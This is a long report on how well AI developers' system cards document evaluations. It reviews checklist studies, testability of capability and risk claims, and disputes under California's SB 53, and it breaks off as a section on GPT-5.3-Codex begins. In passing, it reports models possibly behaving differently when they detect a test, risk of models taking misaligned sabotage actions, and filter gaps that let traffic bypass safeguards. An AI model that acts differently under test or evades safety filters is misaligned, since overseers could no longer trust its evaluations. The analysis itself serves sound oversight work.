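Public grades can prompt quick fixes, but agencies improved most reliably on tasks that took only a web page and a few names. Anyone grading system cards should therefore score clarity separately from completeness and choose the passages without the developer's help. To show whether cards were improving, the grader would have to ask readers similar questions every year, which the Center never did. The checks would also have to continue as long as the mandate lasted, because the SEC's early gains faded.

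## What reviewers found when they checked published system cards

Since 2025, researchers have repeatedly graded system cards for completeness rather than clarity, using checklists, expert panels and, in one case, three language models. Most found that developers publish plenty of test scores but omit much of what a reader needs to interpret those scores or repeat the tests.

### Three reports against STREAM

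The most detailed review of individual tests covers three reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) checked each report's chemical and biological benchmarks against STREAM, a reporting checklist they had helped write. They chose these reports partly for being among the most detailed at the time. All three came out before STREAM, so the companies had not written them to meet the checklist.

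Scoring took judgment, even with STREAM's written rubric. For most tests, two of the three researchers separately scored each criterion and gave a reason. All three then discussed the differences and put the few they couldn't resolve to a majority vote. Only one researcher did the initial scoring for the Gemini report because time was short. The companies' safety teams had a chance to object before the researchers finalized the scores.

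At least one of the three reports earned partial or full credit on each of 16 criteria out of the 23 in the researchers' tally, and at least one earned full credit on each of eight of those. No report earned any credit on the other seven. The total of 16 overstates each company's performance because it combines the best entries from all three reports. Anthropic's best result on any single test was 11 of 23 applicable criteria, and Google DeepMind's was 5 of 19. OpenAI met 11 of 20 on one test and 8 of 22 on another.

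The companies often omitted different things. For example, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all used a version of the Virology Capabilities Test. Google DeepMind gave confidence intervals for its scores but no human baseline, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave a human baseline but no confidence intervals.

The seven unmet criteria included sample questions, a full account of elicitation, and falsification conditions. Anthropic's report described a private test of 33 questions about biological weapons. Without a sample question, readers couldn't tell whether it tested recall of facts or the ability to plan, and so couldn't judge how worrying a high score would be.

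Anthropic published a threshold for each benchmark but didn't explain what combination of results would have changed its conclusion about the model's overall risk. Reed and colleagues suggest that developers announce such conditions in advance as a non-binding guide, because experts may have good reasons to weigh the evidence as a whole.

### A tie that depended on the form of the test

The virology test, which asks models to find problems in laboratory protocols, shows how a small choice of method can change what readers conclude. For its o3 report, OpenAI used a version in which the model picks one correct answer, and o3 did no better than its predecessor, o1. SecureBio, which developed the test, later tested both models with the version it recommends, in which a model must identify every correct answer.

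| Form of the test | o1 | o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Pick one correct answer | 59% | 59% |
| Identify all the correct answers | 35% | 44% |

The newer model scored about a quarter higher than the older one on the harder form of the virology troubleshooting test, but the first row alone shows no improvement. Reed and colleagues think the easier form may be saturated, meaning that better models no longer get better scores on it.

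OpenAI couldn't have followed SecureBio's recommendation, because SecureBio published it after the o3 report came out. OpenAI stated which form it used, but didn't warn readers that the easier form might hide an improvement. It did clearly explain its changes to ProtocolQA, another test in the same report. OpenAI also used an early version of the virology test with slightly different questions, so the form may not account for the whole difference between the two rows.

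The form of a test also matters when readers compare models with people. Google DeepMind had compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores and found that Gemini beat the experts on three of six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. But the experts had taken the harder form of the virology test and Gemini the easier one, which favors Gemini. Reed and colleagues disclosed this in a note, but a reader who skipped it would overestimate Gemini's lead.

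### Claims too vague to test

Khuu and colleagues went through the whole GPT-5 card, not only the chemical and biological tests, and collected every claim that the system had or lacked some ability, or that OpenAI had reduced some threat. Two annotators, one experienced in AI safety and the other in machine learning, did the initial work. They then met for about ten hours with an expert on safety-critical systems to agree on a list.

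The reviewers found 74 claims and inferred the requirement each seemed meant to satisfy, for a total of 22 requirements. For 29 of the claims, the requirement was that GPT-5 should have little or no ability to help with chemical or biological weapons. OpenAI relied on one threshold assessment and its safeguards for chemistry, but had three additional lines of evidence for biology. Safeguards made up half of all the evidence for this requirement, so much of the case would fail if the safeguards failed.

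Other requirements had almost no support. One was "GPT-5 shall be fair", and the only evidence was the model's scores on BBQ, a benchmark for social bias. OpenAI didn't define fairness or say which groups and situations it meant. An outsider could rerun BBQ and get the same scores without knowing whether GPT-5 met the requirement, because OpenAI hadn't said what score would count as unfair. Khuu and colleagues also cite researchers who found that BBQ needed new questions to capture biases specific to Korea.

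A testable claim of fairness would have to name a situation and a limit. For example, OpenAI could have claimed that when two job applications differ only in the applicant's name, GPT-5 recommends them at rates within two percentage points of each other. That is much narrower than "fair", but an outsider could disprove it if it were false.

OpenAI described only its plans for further research on emotional dependency, and Khuu and colleagues found no evidence in the card that would let a reader judge the company's progress. A lawsuit filed the same month alleged that ChatGPT had encouraged a 16-year-old, Adam Raine, to take his own life.

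The researchers inferred the 22 requirements, which OpenAI didn't write, and at least one looks mistaken. It requires GPT-5 to maximize its ability to improve itself "within a defined scope", but OpenAI's framework tracks that ability as a danger. The 74 claims are more reliable because the researchers linked each one to a passage in the card. They studied only one card in this depth, but report that an earlier, preliminary analysis of cards from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google was consistent with their findings.

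### Missing settings and unnamed testers

Even a precise claim is hard to check if nobody knows how the developer ran the test. Ghosh and colleagues used their Evaluation Cards software to look for the few settings an outsider would need to repeat each published result. Out of 50,461 combinations of a model, a test and a scoring rule, 96.5% lacked at least one of these settings. The maximum length of an answer was missing from 95.6% and the temperature setting from 93.9%. Every result from tests of agents lacked the evaluation plan.

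Developers documented their settings less completely than independent evaluators did. The database had results from both a developer and an independent evaluator for 180 model-benchmark pairs. On average, the independent evaluators supplied 16.6% of the basic settings and the developers supplied 0.0%.

These figures describe a database rather than system cards. The database draws on leaderboards and community contributions as well as companies' own results, so it may lack a setting that a developer mentioned deep in a PDF. Ghosh and colleagues argue that the gaps come from public reporting and would appear on any platform using the same sources. They may be right, but they don't show how often a patient reader would find the missing settings in the original documents.

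Outsiders rarely report a second result either. For 98.2% of 49,865 model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported results. In 181 cases, several organizations had reported the same measure for the same model, and in 94 of those, their scores differed by more than the software's 5% threshold. Chance could explain some of these differences, and the software can't determine which organization was right.

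*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) found a similar problem among the 13 companies it examined. The companies tested their main models extensively but often revealed too little about their methods for anyone else to repeat the tests. None adequately disclosed how much of its training data overlapped with the test questions. A model that has already seen the questions may score well by remembering the answers, and an outsider who reran the test would get the same misleading result.

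*Audit Cards* (2025), a study of evaluation reports, found that most omitted the evaluators' backgrounds, their conflicts of interest and how much access they had to the model. The GPT-5 card mentions a campaign with 12 independent experts who had PhDs but doesn't name them. Khuu and colleagues accept that OpenAI may have had good reasons for this, but OpenAI didn't give any.

### Why the rankings disagree

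Wan and colleagues score each company on 100 yes-or-no questions about what it discloses, from the sources of its training data to how it enforces its usage rules. In December 2025, the average was about 41, and scores ranged from 95 for IBM to 14 for xAI and Midjourney. Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 36.

The average had been 58 in 2024, but Wan and colleagues had since changed many of the questions. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI Is on the Decline* mentions the change but still presents the fall as evidence that companies have become less open. The scores alone can't separate the effect of tougher questions from that of greater secrecy, but a few direct comparisons can. For instance, AI21 Labs disclosed the computing, energy and carbon emissions behind its main model in 2024 but not in 2025.

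Seven of the 13 companies submitted their own reports, and the researchers gathered the information themselves for the other six, including Anthropic and xAI. Companies that submitted reports and discussed them with the researchers scored considerably higher, which suggests that some of the missing information would be easy to supply if a law required it.

*AI Transparency Atlas*, also from December 2025, gave xAI about 80%. Its software searched the web for information on each of 50 models, and three language models then labeled the coverage of each topic as detailed, mentioned or absent. The majority label determined the score. The whole evaluation cost less than $3.

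The two rankings differ mainly in what they count. In the Atlas, safety tests and critical risks make up 45% of the score, and xAI had written about several of them in its card for Grok 4.1. In the Transparency Index, 34 of the 100 questions concern the data, computing and other resources that went into a model, and 36 concern its distribution and use. A company can therefore describe its safety tests at some length and still score badly on the Index. The Atlas is also less reliable, because its paper reports no comparison with human scorers and describes 23 subsections but lists 36.

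The review's account of the gaps is more useful than its ranking. Each model could earn up to 4 points for documenting tests of deception, and the 50 models together lost 148 of a possible 200 points because documentation was missing. They also lost 124 of 200 points for missing documentation on hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact, and 116 of 200 for missing documentation on child safety.

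*Preventing AI-Generated CSAM Necessitates New Approaches to AI Safety* (2026) found a similar gap on child safety when it checked the public documents of 14 popular image and video generators for tests related to child sexual abuse material. Among those with a card, only OpenAI's Sora models had sections devoted to the subject. Midjourney, Grok Imagine, Pika and Luma had no public card. The study cautions that companies may have safeguards they don't describe.

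### Newer cards

The broadest review of 2026 cards is the *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The institute's staff compiled evidence on nine companies up to June 3, and seven outside experts graded it. The table shows the staff's findings on tests for chemical and biological risk.

| Model | Developer's conclusion | Evidence the developer reported |
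|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (Anthropic) | Hard to be confident about CB-1; has not reached CB-2 | Trials with nine biology and two chemistry experts; tests of virology, DNA screening and sequence design |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | High, below Critical | 350 unpublished virology questions; 108 laboratory questions with a baseline from 19 people with PhDs; outside tests |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google DeepMind) | Below the level that triggers an alert | Multiple-choice and open-ended questions; early results from a laboratory trial |
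| Muse Spark (Meta) | High risk without safeguards, moderate or lower with them | Tests of laboratory knowledge and of scientific work with tools |
| Grok 4.1 (xAI) | No risk level given | Tests of biology and chemistry knowledge, with human baselines |
| GLM 5 (Z.ai) | None given | A statement that it released the version it tested, but no details |
| DeepSeek V4, Qwen 3.5 Max (Alibaba), Mistral Large 3 | None given | None |

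The best of these documents seem to have improved since the spring of 2025. OpenAI gave the number of questions and the size of the human comparison group for several tests. It also justified its conclusion by noting that GPT-5.5 scored below preset thresholds on the tests most relevant to the Critical level. That is close to the falsification condition that Reed and colleagues couldn't find in any report. But nobody appears to have scored the newer cards against STREAM, so this comparison is rough.

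The institute's experts still gave no company higher than a C+ for risk assessment. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind got that grade, Meta got a D+, xAI got a D-, and the other four companies failed. The report recommends that the three companies with a C+ make the thresholds in their safety frameworks measurable.

These grades cover more than system cards. Risk assessment, for example, includes programs that pay outsiders to find flaws. Each expert decided how much weight to give each item. The overall grade also reflects the institute's policy preferences, because one indicator is whether a company endorsed a 2025 call to prohibit the development of superintelligence for now. The evidence predates the cards for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra.

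Documentation is thinner for products built on models. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a Cambridge-led study, looked at 30 AI agents. Only four had a system card for the agent itself, and 25 disclosed no results from internal safety tests, according to IBTimes Singapore's *Most AI Agents Skip Safety Reports*. Many developers relied on the documents for the underlying model, even though an agent's tools, memory and rules also affect how it behaves.

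Documentation is also thinner for many models that anyone can download. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) found that their cards often include a warning that a model "may generate harmful content" without describing any test or observed failure. The amount of safety language depended more on which company had made the model than on how many people used it.

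According to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*, the research firm SemiAnalysis found a published safety result for only 31 of the 857 models that nine Chinese companies released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. Only nine had one by launch. The firm gave no comparable figure for American companies. Its count treats a minor release from 2021 the same as a leading model from 2026, so it probably makes the companies' recent flagship models look worse documented than they are. Still, the firm found that none of the major Chinese developers had published tests of a leading text model covering cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks together.

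### What none of the reviewers tested

These reviewers checked what developers had written, and none set out to verify it by rerunning the tests. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it "must assume official reports are truthful" and calls this a significant limitation. Invented or mistaken results could therefore score well in any of these reviews.

The virology example came closest to a check, because Reed and colleagues could compare OpenAI's scores with SecureBio's. The comparison didn't show that OpenAI had reported anything false, since both models may well have scored 59% on the form OpenAI used. The reviewers could see the problem only because someone else had the questions, access to both models and a reason to test them.

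Reviewers also can't tell from public documents whether a company skipped a test or ran it and kept the result private. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to see internal records partly for this reason. The difference matters to a regulator because the company may need to run a new test, or only to release a result it already has.

None of the reviewers asked ordinary readers to explain what a card meant. The Transparency Index used to include a question about whether laypeople could understand a developer's description of its model's risks, but the researchers answered it themselves. In the 2025 edition, they ask only whether the developer discloses the risks it considered.

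## Which capability and risk claims can be tested, and which cannot

Some of the claims these reviewers read would have been easy to check. Anyone can confirm a release date in a minute, but no test, even one run by the developer, can prove that a model is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. The table lists seven claims that developers often make, from easiest to hardest to check.

| Claim | Evidence that would show it false | Who could get that evidence | What a rule could demand |
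|---|---|---|---|
| "We released the model on this date" | Proof that customers used it earlier | Anyone who kept a record | Dates of first outside access and of general release |
| "It scored 60% on this public test" | A clearly different score under the same settings | Anyone with the tested version and the settings | Model version, settings, number of questions and number of tries |
| "It scored 60% on our private test" | A rerun, or the original test logs | An outsider with confidential access | A copy of the test for an independent body |
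| "It is better than our last model" | Equal results from both models under equal conditions | Anyone with both models and a hard enough test | Both models' results, with the same tools and budget |
| "It does not reach the threshold" | The model doing what the threshold describes | Skilled testers using a version without safeguards | The effort the testers made, and the result that would have changed the verdict |
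| "Our safeguards are sufficient" | Someone getting past them, or traffic they don't cover | Authorized attackers; auditors with access to logs | The number of attempts, and every place where the safeguards are off |
| "The risk of catastrophe is low" | No single test | Nobody, before the harm happens | A scenario, an argument, forecasts and recorded dissent |

### Dates and public scores

Disputes over dates are mostly about what counts as a release. According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected organizations, but not the general public, on April 7, 2026, through Project Glasswing, a program for securing software. Because SB 53 doesn't count access given mainly for development or evaluation as deployment, a company could dispute which date matters. A rule that required the dates of both limited access and general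 release would avoid the argument.

Scores are harder to check because an outsider who reruns a test will rarely get exactly the same number. A model's answers vary from run to run, and the questions are only a sample of those the testers could have asked. The usual formula for the 95% margin of error on a score is:

Margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

Anthropic's private test of bioweapons knowledge in the Claude Opus 4 report had 33 questions. A score of 60% on a test that size has a 95% margin of error of 1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 33), or about 17 points, so the model's true success rate on such questions could be from about 43% to 77%. If an outsider wrote 33 similar questions and the model scored 45%, the two results wouldn't contradict each other. Halving the margin takes four times as many questions, and reducing it to five points takes about 370.

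An accurate score can still mislead if it counts only one try at each question. For *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) at Google wrote 544 questions that are easy for most people, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. The researchers gave the exam to 18 models several times and scored both single tries and consistent success.

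| Measure | Five best models |
|---|---|
| Right on a single try | 96% to 98% |
| Right at least once in four tries | 100% |
| Right every time, across repeated tries and all variants in a family | 80.5% to 92.4%, average 85.8% |

Across all 18 models, the gap between the last two measures ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points. A model that was right 97% of the time and made errors at random would answer all four variants correctly on all four attempts only about 61% of the time. The best models did better than that, which suggests that their errors cluster on certain kinds of questions. About 73% of all wrong answers were on visual perception.

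The exam overstates how often models fail at simple tasks in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept only starting questions that at least one of five leading models had gotten wrong. Google also tested its own models alongside its rivals'. But the difference between succeeding at least once in several tries and succeeding every time matters for any system card. Dangerous abilities should be measured by the best of several tries, because an attacker can try again, and safeguards by consistent success, because they have to work every time. A rule could require developers to report both figures and the number of tries.

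### Private scores

Developers have good reasons to keep some tests private. Published questions can end up in a model's training data, and some questions about weapons would be dangerous to publish.

An outsider can't check a score on a test that only the developer has. A rule could require the developer to give a copy of the test to an independent body, which could rerun it or read the logs of the original run. The public could still see part of the test. Kelly and colleagues, for example, published only about a fifth of their exam. Reed and colleagues point out that a developer who publishes a single sample question keeps many of the benefits of secrecy.

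### Why a failed test proves little

A low score is weaker evidence than a high one, because better tools can raise it a lot without any change to the model. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) gives an example. GPT-4 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, exploited only 5% of the security flaws of one common type in a benchmark. When another team gave the same model better tools, it exploited 71% of these flaws on a single attempt and 100% with several attempts.

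Barnett and Thiergart work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned of the dangers of advanced AI. They argue that tests can establish a lower bound on a model's abilities but not an upper bound, because testers have no principled way to tell whether they have found everything a model can do.

Newer models show the same problem. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimates how long a human expert would need for the hacking tasks that a model can complete. It limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens so that it can compare models over time. Under that limit, GPT-5.5 solved five of AISI's six longest tasks on every attempt. It also solved the sixth on every attempt once AISI removed the limit, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*.

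In AISI's tests, Claude Mythos Preview completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* concludes that the model is "at least capable" of attacking small, weakly defended systems on its own once it has access to the network. The simulation had no active defenders, so AISI didn't claim that the model could attack a well-defended company.

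The model also failed to complete a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which focused on industrial control systems. AISI cautioned that this didn't necessarily show a weakness at attacking such systems, because the model got stuck in an ordinary office-computing part of the exercise. A newer version of Mythos Preview later completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts, so the failure was not a lasting limit. The newer version was stronger, however, so its success doesn't prove that the first version had a hidden ability.

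Models may also behave differently when they detect a test, a concern that METR (2026) raised about Anthropic's alignment results for Claude Opus 4.6.

A developer's claim about what a model can do means little without a description of how hard the testers tried. *Frontier Lag* (2026), a study of academic papers on AI, argues that a capability claim without that description is a claim about one testing setup. It cites work by METR in which changes in tools and prompting made more difference than moving to a newer model. A rule could require developers to report how much time and computing power their testers used, and which tools. It could also prohibit developers from stating that a model cannot do something when the evidence shows only that their testers did not get it to do so.

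*AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) accepts that testing may seriously underestimate abilities, so it recommends treating every result as a lower bound and leaving a safety margin. That is sensible, but nobody knows how wide the margin should be. In the GPT-4 Turbo case, it would have had to cover a twentyfold increase over the first score.

### "Better than the last model"

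Comparing two models avoids part of this problem. If testers give both the same tools, time and questions, weak elicitation may hold them back to a similar degree. The comparison can still fail if the test is too easy, as the two versions of the virology test showed, or if the conditions differ.

In its system card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic described a "striking leap" in benchmark scores over Claude Opus 4.6. At launch, it also claimed a leap in the model's ability to find security flaws and to exploit them. Critics suspected Anthropic of exaggerating, partly because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well on several tests. In June 2026, Epoch AI, a research group, reviewed the public evidence and assessed the claims about finding flaws and exploiting them separately.

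Epoch AI measured how well models exploit flaws by combining about 15 cybersecurity benchmarks into one index and comparing each model with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend (90% interval 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months).

Epoch AI also explained why some people had seen no difference between the two models. Some testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview, which was much weaker than the one Anthropic gave its partners in April. Scores on several of the first benchmarks were also close to the maximum, so a better model could score only slightly higher. The difference showed up on newer tests, including one with 898 real security flaws.

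This part of the claim was therefore checkable, and it held up. Checking it required a specialist team, newer benchmarks and published results from many sources. Some of those results came from the developers' own system cards, so Epoch AI's confirmation depends partly on the companies' honesty. AISI's separate tests strengthen that confirmation.

Epoch AI knew of no public benchmark that could still measure improvement in finding flaws, so it looked at how many serious flaws 21 notable organizations had recorded. The number was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. Much of this increase may reflect greater spending rather than better models. Project Glasswing offered up to $100 million in credits for using Anthropic's models, and an older model with the same budget might have found many of the same flaws.

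Other evidence was mixed. Several partner companies praised Mythos Preview, but they had received free credits. AISLE, a start-up, claimed that some small open models could recognize several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. In curl, a heavily checked code library, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no sign that it did better than earlier tools, although those tools may have left little to find.

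Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview was very good at finding flaws but that its advantage over earlier models on a fixed budget was unclear. The model seemed to raise fewer false alarms and to judge better how serious a flaw was. On a private Anthropic test that was closer to what was needed, Mythos 5 crashed programs 80% of the time, Mythos Preview 76.7% and Claude Opus 4.8 61.5%. But that test also measures exploitation, and outsiders can't rerun it.

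The missing evidence would not be hard to produce. A developer could run the old and new models on the same code with the same budget, then have reviewers count the real flaws without knowing which model found them. A rule could require this test whenever a company claims an improvement in a dangerous ability. The results would fit well in Illinois's machine-readable summaries.

### "Does not reach the threshold"

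Testers can disprove a claim that a model lacks an ability, but they cannot prove it. For misuse, Barnett and Thiergart think that testers could in principle give reasonable assurance if they were better than any attacker at getting dangerous help from the model. Testers have some advantages over attackers because they can use a version of the model without safety training, or train it further on the dangerous task. They lose those advantages if someone steals the model's weights or the developer publishes them.

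A team of specialists can probably do more with a model than people with basic technical training could, and Anthropic's CB-1 threshold concerns the latter group. Claims about CB-1 are therefore easier to test than claims about CB-2, which concerns well-funded teams. Barnett and Thiergart doubt that testers can match a hostile government, and the most a government could achieve is usually classified.

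Developers rely more on opinion once their tests become too easy for their models. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't fully automate research and development in important fields, and that the risk from such automation was therefore very low. The model had already reached the top of most of the company's tests of autonomous work, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR read the survey questions and other unpublished material for its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*.

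The employee survey's main question was whether Opus 4.6, with modest improvements to its tools, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so an employee who put the chance at 1% had to choose the same answer as one who put it at 45%. The survey also asked about abilities "that we don't expect to see", and METR thought this wording might nudge people toward reassuring answers.

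Five of the 16 employees first gave answers that implied a higher risk. Anthropic contacted those five to clarify their answers and reported that no participant believed the model had reached the threshold. But one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR objected that Anthropic had counted a missing response as a negative one, and expected the company to correct this.

METR still agreed that the risk was very low. Its own tests supported that conclusion, and months of public use had produced no credible report of the model automating a major field. But METR found the evidence in Anthropic's report inadequate to support it. Readers with only the report couldn't have found the miscount, because that required access to the individual answers.

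The review also depended on Anthropic's cooperation. METR had signed a nondisclosure agreement, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it didn't, and it made no redactions. METR wants future agreements to let the company remove only sensitive details.

A rule could make a survey more informative, though the survey still couldn't prove that an ability is absent. The rule could require developers to publish the questions, the number of people asked, their first and final answers, and the answer options. METR suggests adding an option for a chance below 1%, using neutral wording, and asking more people.

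### "Our safeguards are sufficient"

If testers try 300 times to get past a filter and never succeed, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 1%. A filter that fails at a rate of p has a (1 − p)^300 chance of showing no failures in 300 independent attempts, and that chance is 5% when p is about 0.0099. Dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives nearly the same value of p.

A filter that fails 1% of the time offers little protection against a determined attacker. Someone who made 300 independent attempts would have about a 95% chance of getting through at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, because attackers learn from each refusal, and one who finds a method that works can repeat and share it.

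The test also provides no information about places where the filter isn't running. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its filters against biological weapons had not covered its platforms for human feedback, where contractors talk to models and rate the answers. The gap lasted from May 2025 until April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Roughly 50,000 people had access and produced about 133 million exchanges. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off the logging that would have sent suspicious conversations for review.

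Anthropic then had one of its models search every message people had sent in that period, and the model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from authorized attempts to find weaknesses. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. This is reassuring, but a harmful conversation that the model failed to flag would probably have gone unread, and no outsider repeated the search.

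Anthropic published its February Risk Report while the gap was open, and the report didn't consider the feedback platforms. The company now judges that the risk from its models in February was low, rather than very low as it had written in the report. It also said that finding this problem made it more likely that there were others like it.

Testers can check whether a filter blocks a known set of requests, and an auditor with access to a company's systems can check whether the filter covers all of the company's traffic. Neither can show that nobody will ever get past it. A rule could therefore require companies to disclose the number and type of attempts to get past the filter, the skills of the people who made them, and a list of every group of users whose traffic the safeguards don't cover. An auditor could check that list, and a false entry would be a misstatement about how the company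 manages catastrophic risk.

### "The risk of catastrophe is low"

The calculations used in filter tests don't apply to disasters on the scale that SB 53 covers, which involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries.

A claim that a model is very unlikely to help cause a mass killing is hard to test. To show with 95% confidence that something happens less than once in a million uses, testers would need about three million independent trials without a failure. Those trials would also have to resemble real use, and nobody has a representative sample of people who would attempt mass murder. For a disaster to happen, someone has to want to cause it, get past the safeguards, receive help that makes a real difference and then succeed at everything else. Tests of the model measure at most two of these steps, getting past the safeguards and receiving useful help.

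The absence of disasters so far is also weak evidence. By the same formula, one year without a catastrophe is consistent with a yearly risk of up to 95%, and three such years with a yearly risk of up to about 63%. There are good reasons to think the risk is lower, but they come from other knowledge. METR used this type of evidence when it reviewed a separate Anthropic report on sabotage risk from Opus 4.6. It said that weeks of public use without major incidents made it more confident in the company's conclusion. Those weeks are a good reason to doubt that the model misbehaves often, but they are much weaker evidence about something that might happen once in a decade.

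Verbal risk ratings are also imprecise. The Next Web reports that when Anthropic raised its misalignment rating to "low", it wrote that its own arguments probably still supported "very low". Without a number or range for either term, no event could show that one rating was right and the other wrong.

The reasons behind a rating can be false, and some of them can be checked. The February rating for biological weapons was, in effect, based on the assumption that only filtered traffic mattered. An auditor with a list of Anthropic's platforms could have found the mistake.

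### What a rule could demand instead

When nobody can test a developer's conclusion, a rule can require the developer to disclose its reasoning. That reasoning could start with a threat scenario describing who might cause the harm, what they would need and which part the model might supply. STREAM already calls for a scenario for each test. Without one, readers can't tell whether a test is relevant. Anthropic, for example, used AI research as an early warning for automation in other sciences. METR thought this was probably right but wanted an explicit argument for it, because a model might become dangerous in another field first.

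The developer should then say which results would change its conclusion. McCaslin and colleagues ask developers to state which results on each test would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous ability. A falsification condition for the research-automation threshold might read: "We decided before testing to treat the model as having reached the threshold if more than 4 of 40 researchers put the chance above 10%, or if it completed 3 of 10 month-long projects without help." The numbers are invented, but a reader could tell from the results whether the developer had kept to them.

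The third requirement could be a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe. It sets out each claim, the evidence for it and the assumptions that connect them. Barnett and Thiergart point to two assumptions that such arguments often need. One is that a model that fails a capability test probably can't do the harm in question. The other is that weaker warning signs will appear before a dangerous ability does. If the signs and the ability appeared together, or in quick succession between two rounds of tests, the developer would get no warning. Reviewers can challenge the assumptions once they are written down, though writing them down doesn't make them true.

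In October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) argued that the risk of Anthropic's models taking misaligned actions that contribute to a later catastrophe was very low but not fully negligible. Anthropic published the report with an internal review and an independent one from METR.

METR's later review of the research-automation argument shows the benefit of having separate steps. METR graded the argument's five main claims and found significant problems with the reasoning behind three of them. It was uncertain about one in particular, that a model which can't fully automate research poses little risk of this kind. Progress could still speed up dramatically if AI did all the engineering, experiments and analysis while people only chose the direction. A reader who saw only the conclusion that "the risk is very low" could not have located that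 weak point.

Developers could also make forecasts that someone scores later. STREAM asks for predictions about near-term performance. A common way to score them is the Brier score, the square of the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A developer that gave a 10% chance to an event that then occurred would score 0.81, while one that gave it 60% would score 0.16. One scored forecast means little, but 30 would show whether a company tends to underestimate its models.

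Published numbers let readers measure how far off a trend was, which a rating of "low" does not. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months. Over a year, the first rate multiplies the length by about 2.8 and the second by about 5.9. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then far exceeded both trends. AISI had not offered its curves as predictions, and it warned that its estimates for long tasks came from only six such tasks.

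Finally, a card could record dissent. The August Risk Report included a review by Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic had given access to internal messages, documents and code. The model wrote that one section was "more reassuring than the full record supports", and that Anthropic had redacted an important incident it could have described in general terms. The review also disclosed that senior staff had disagreed over whether to raise the misalignment rating. Anthropic published these criticisms and called them fair. A company's own model is not an independent critic, and this one finished its review in 24 minutes. Still, readers learned that the rating was contested. A rule could require companies to publish human reviewers' criticisms too, with names withheld if the reviewers wished.

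### How companies could game these requirements

Each of these requirements leaves the developer some room to look better than it should. It could set a falsification condition so extreme that no plausible model would meet it. It could forecast only near-certainties, which would give it an excellent Brier score. It could put the weakest assumption of a 200-page safety case in an appendix. Employees may soften their objections if they know the company will publish them. A manager could also question only the people who gave alarming answers, as Anthropic did with its survey, though METR saw no sign of strong pressure in that case.

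A company can also change the threshold. Anthropic's rule on novel weapons used to apply to models that could "significantly help" the relevant attackers. It now applies to models that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. In August, Anthropic wrote that its models might significantly help such attackers but did not meet the new threshold, The Next Web reports. The change may have been justified, since the old wording could cover a great deal of ordinary scientific help.

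Rules could limit some of this. They could require a developer to file its falsification conditions with a regulator before testing, so that it couldn't quietly rewrite them. If the developer changed a threshold, they could require it to report the verdict under both the old and new wording for a year. The regulator could set some of the forecast questions, and outside reviewers could have a contractual right to publish without the developer's approval.

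It is harder to decide what should happen when a model meets a falsification condition. If the law barred the release, companies would choose conditions they never expected to meet, but the conditions would mean little if nothing happened. A reasonable middle course is to let the developer release the model only after publishing an explanation of why it no longer accepts its own test. The conditions would also have to be worded clearly enough for an outsider to apply, because vague wording leads to arguments over whether a company broke its own rules, as happened with OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex.

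Some gaming would get past these measures, but it would leave a public record. Journalists were able to describe the change to Anthropic's weapons threshold and compare the February rating with the August one because the earlier versions were public.

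## How California's law has worked in disputes

SB 53 makes a developer's own safety framework legally binding, so the framework's wording matters a lot. Within six weeks of the law taking effect, OpenAI and a watchdog group were arguing over one rule in OpenAI's framework. The group later accused OpenAI of leaving out risk ratings it had committed to publish, and in November 2026 California sued the company for allegedly misleading the public about its safeguards.

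### GPT-5.3-Codex and an ambiguous rule

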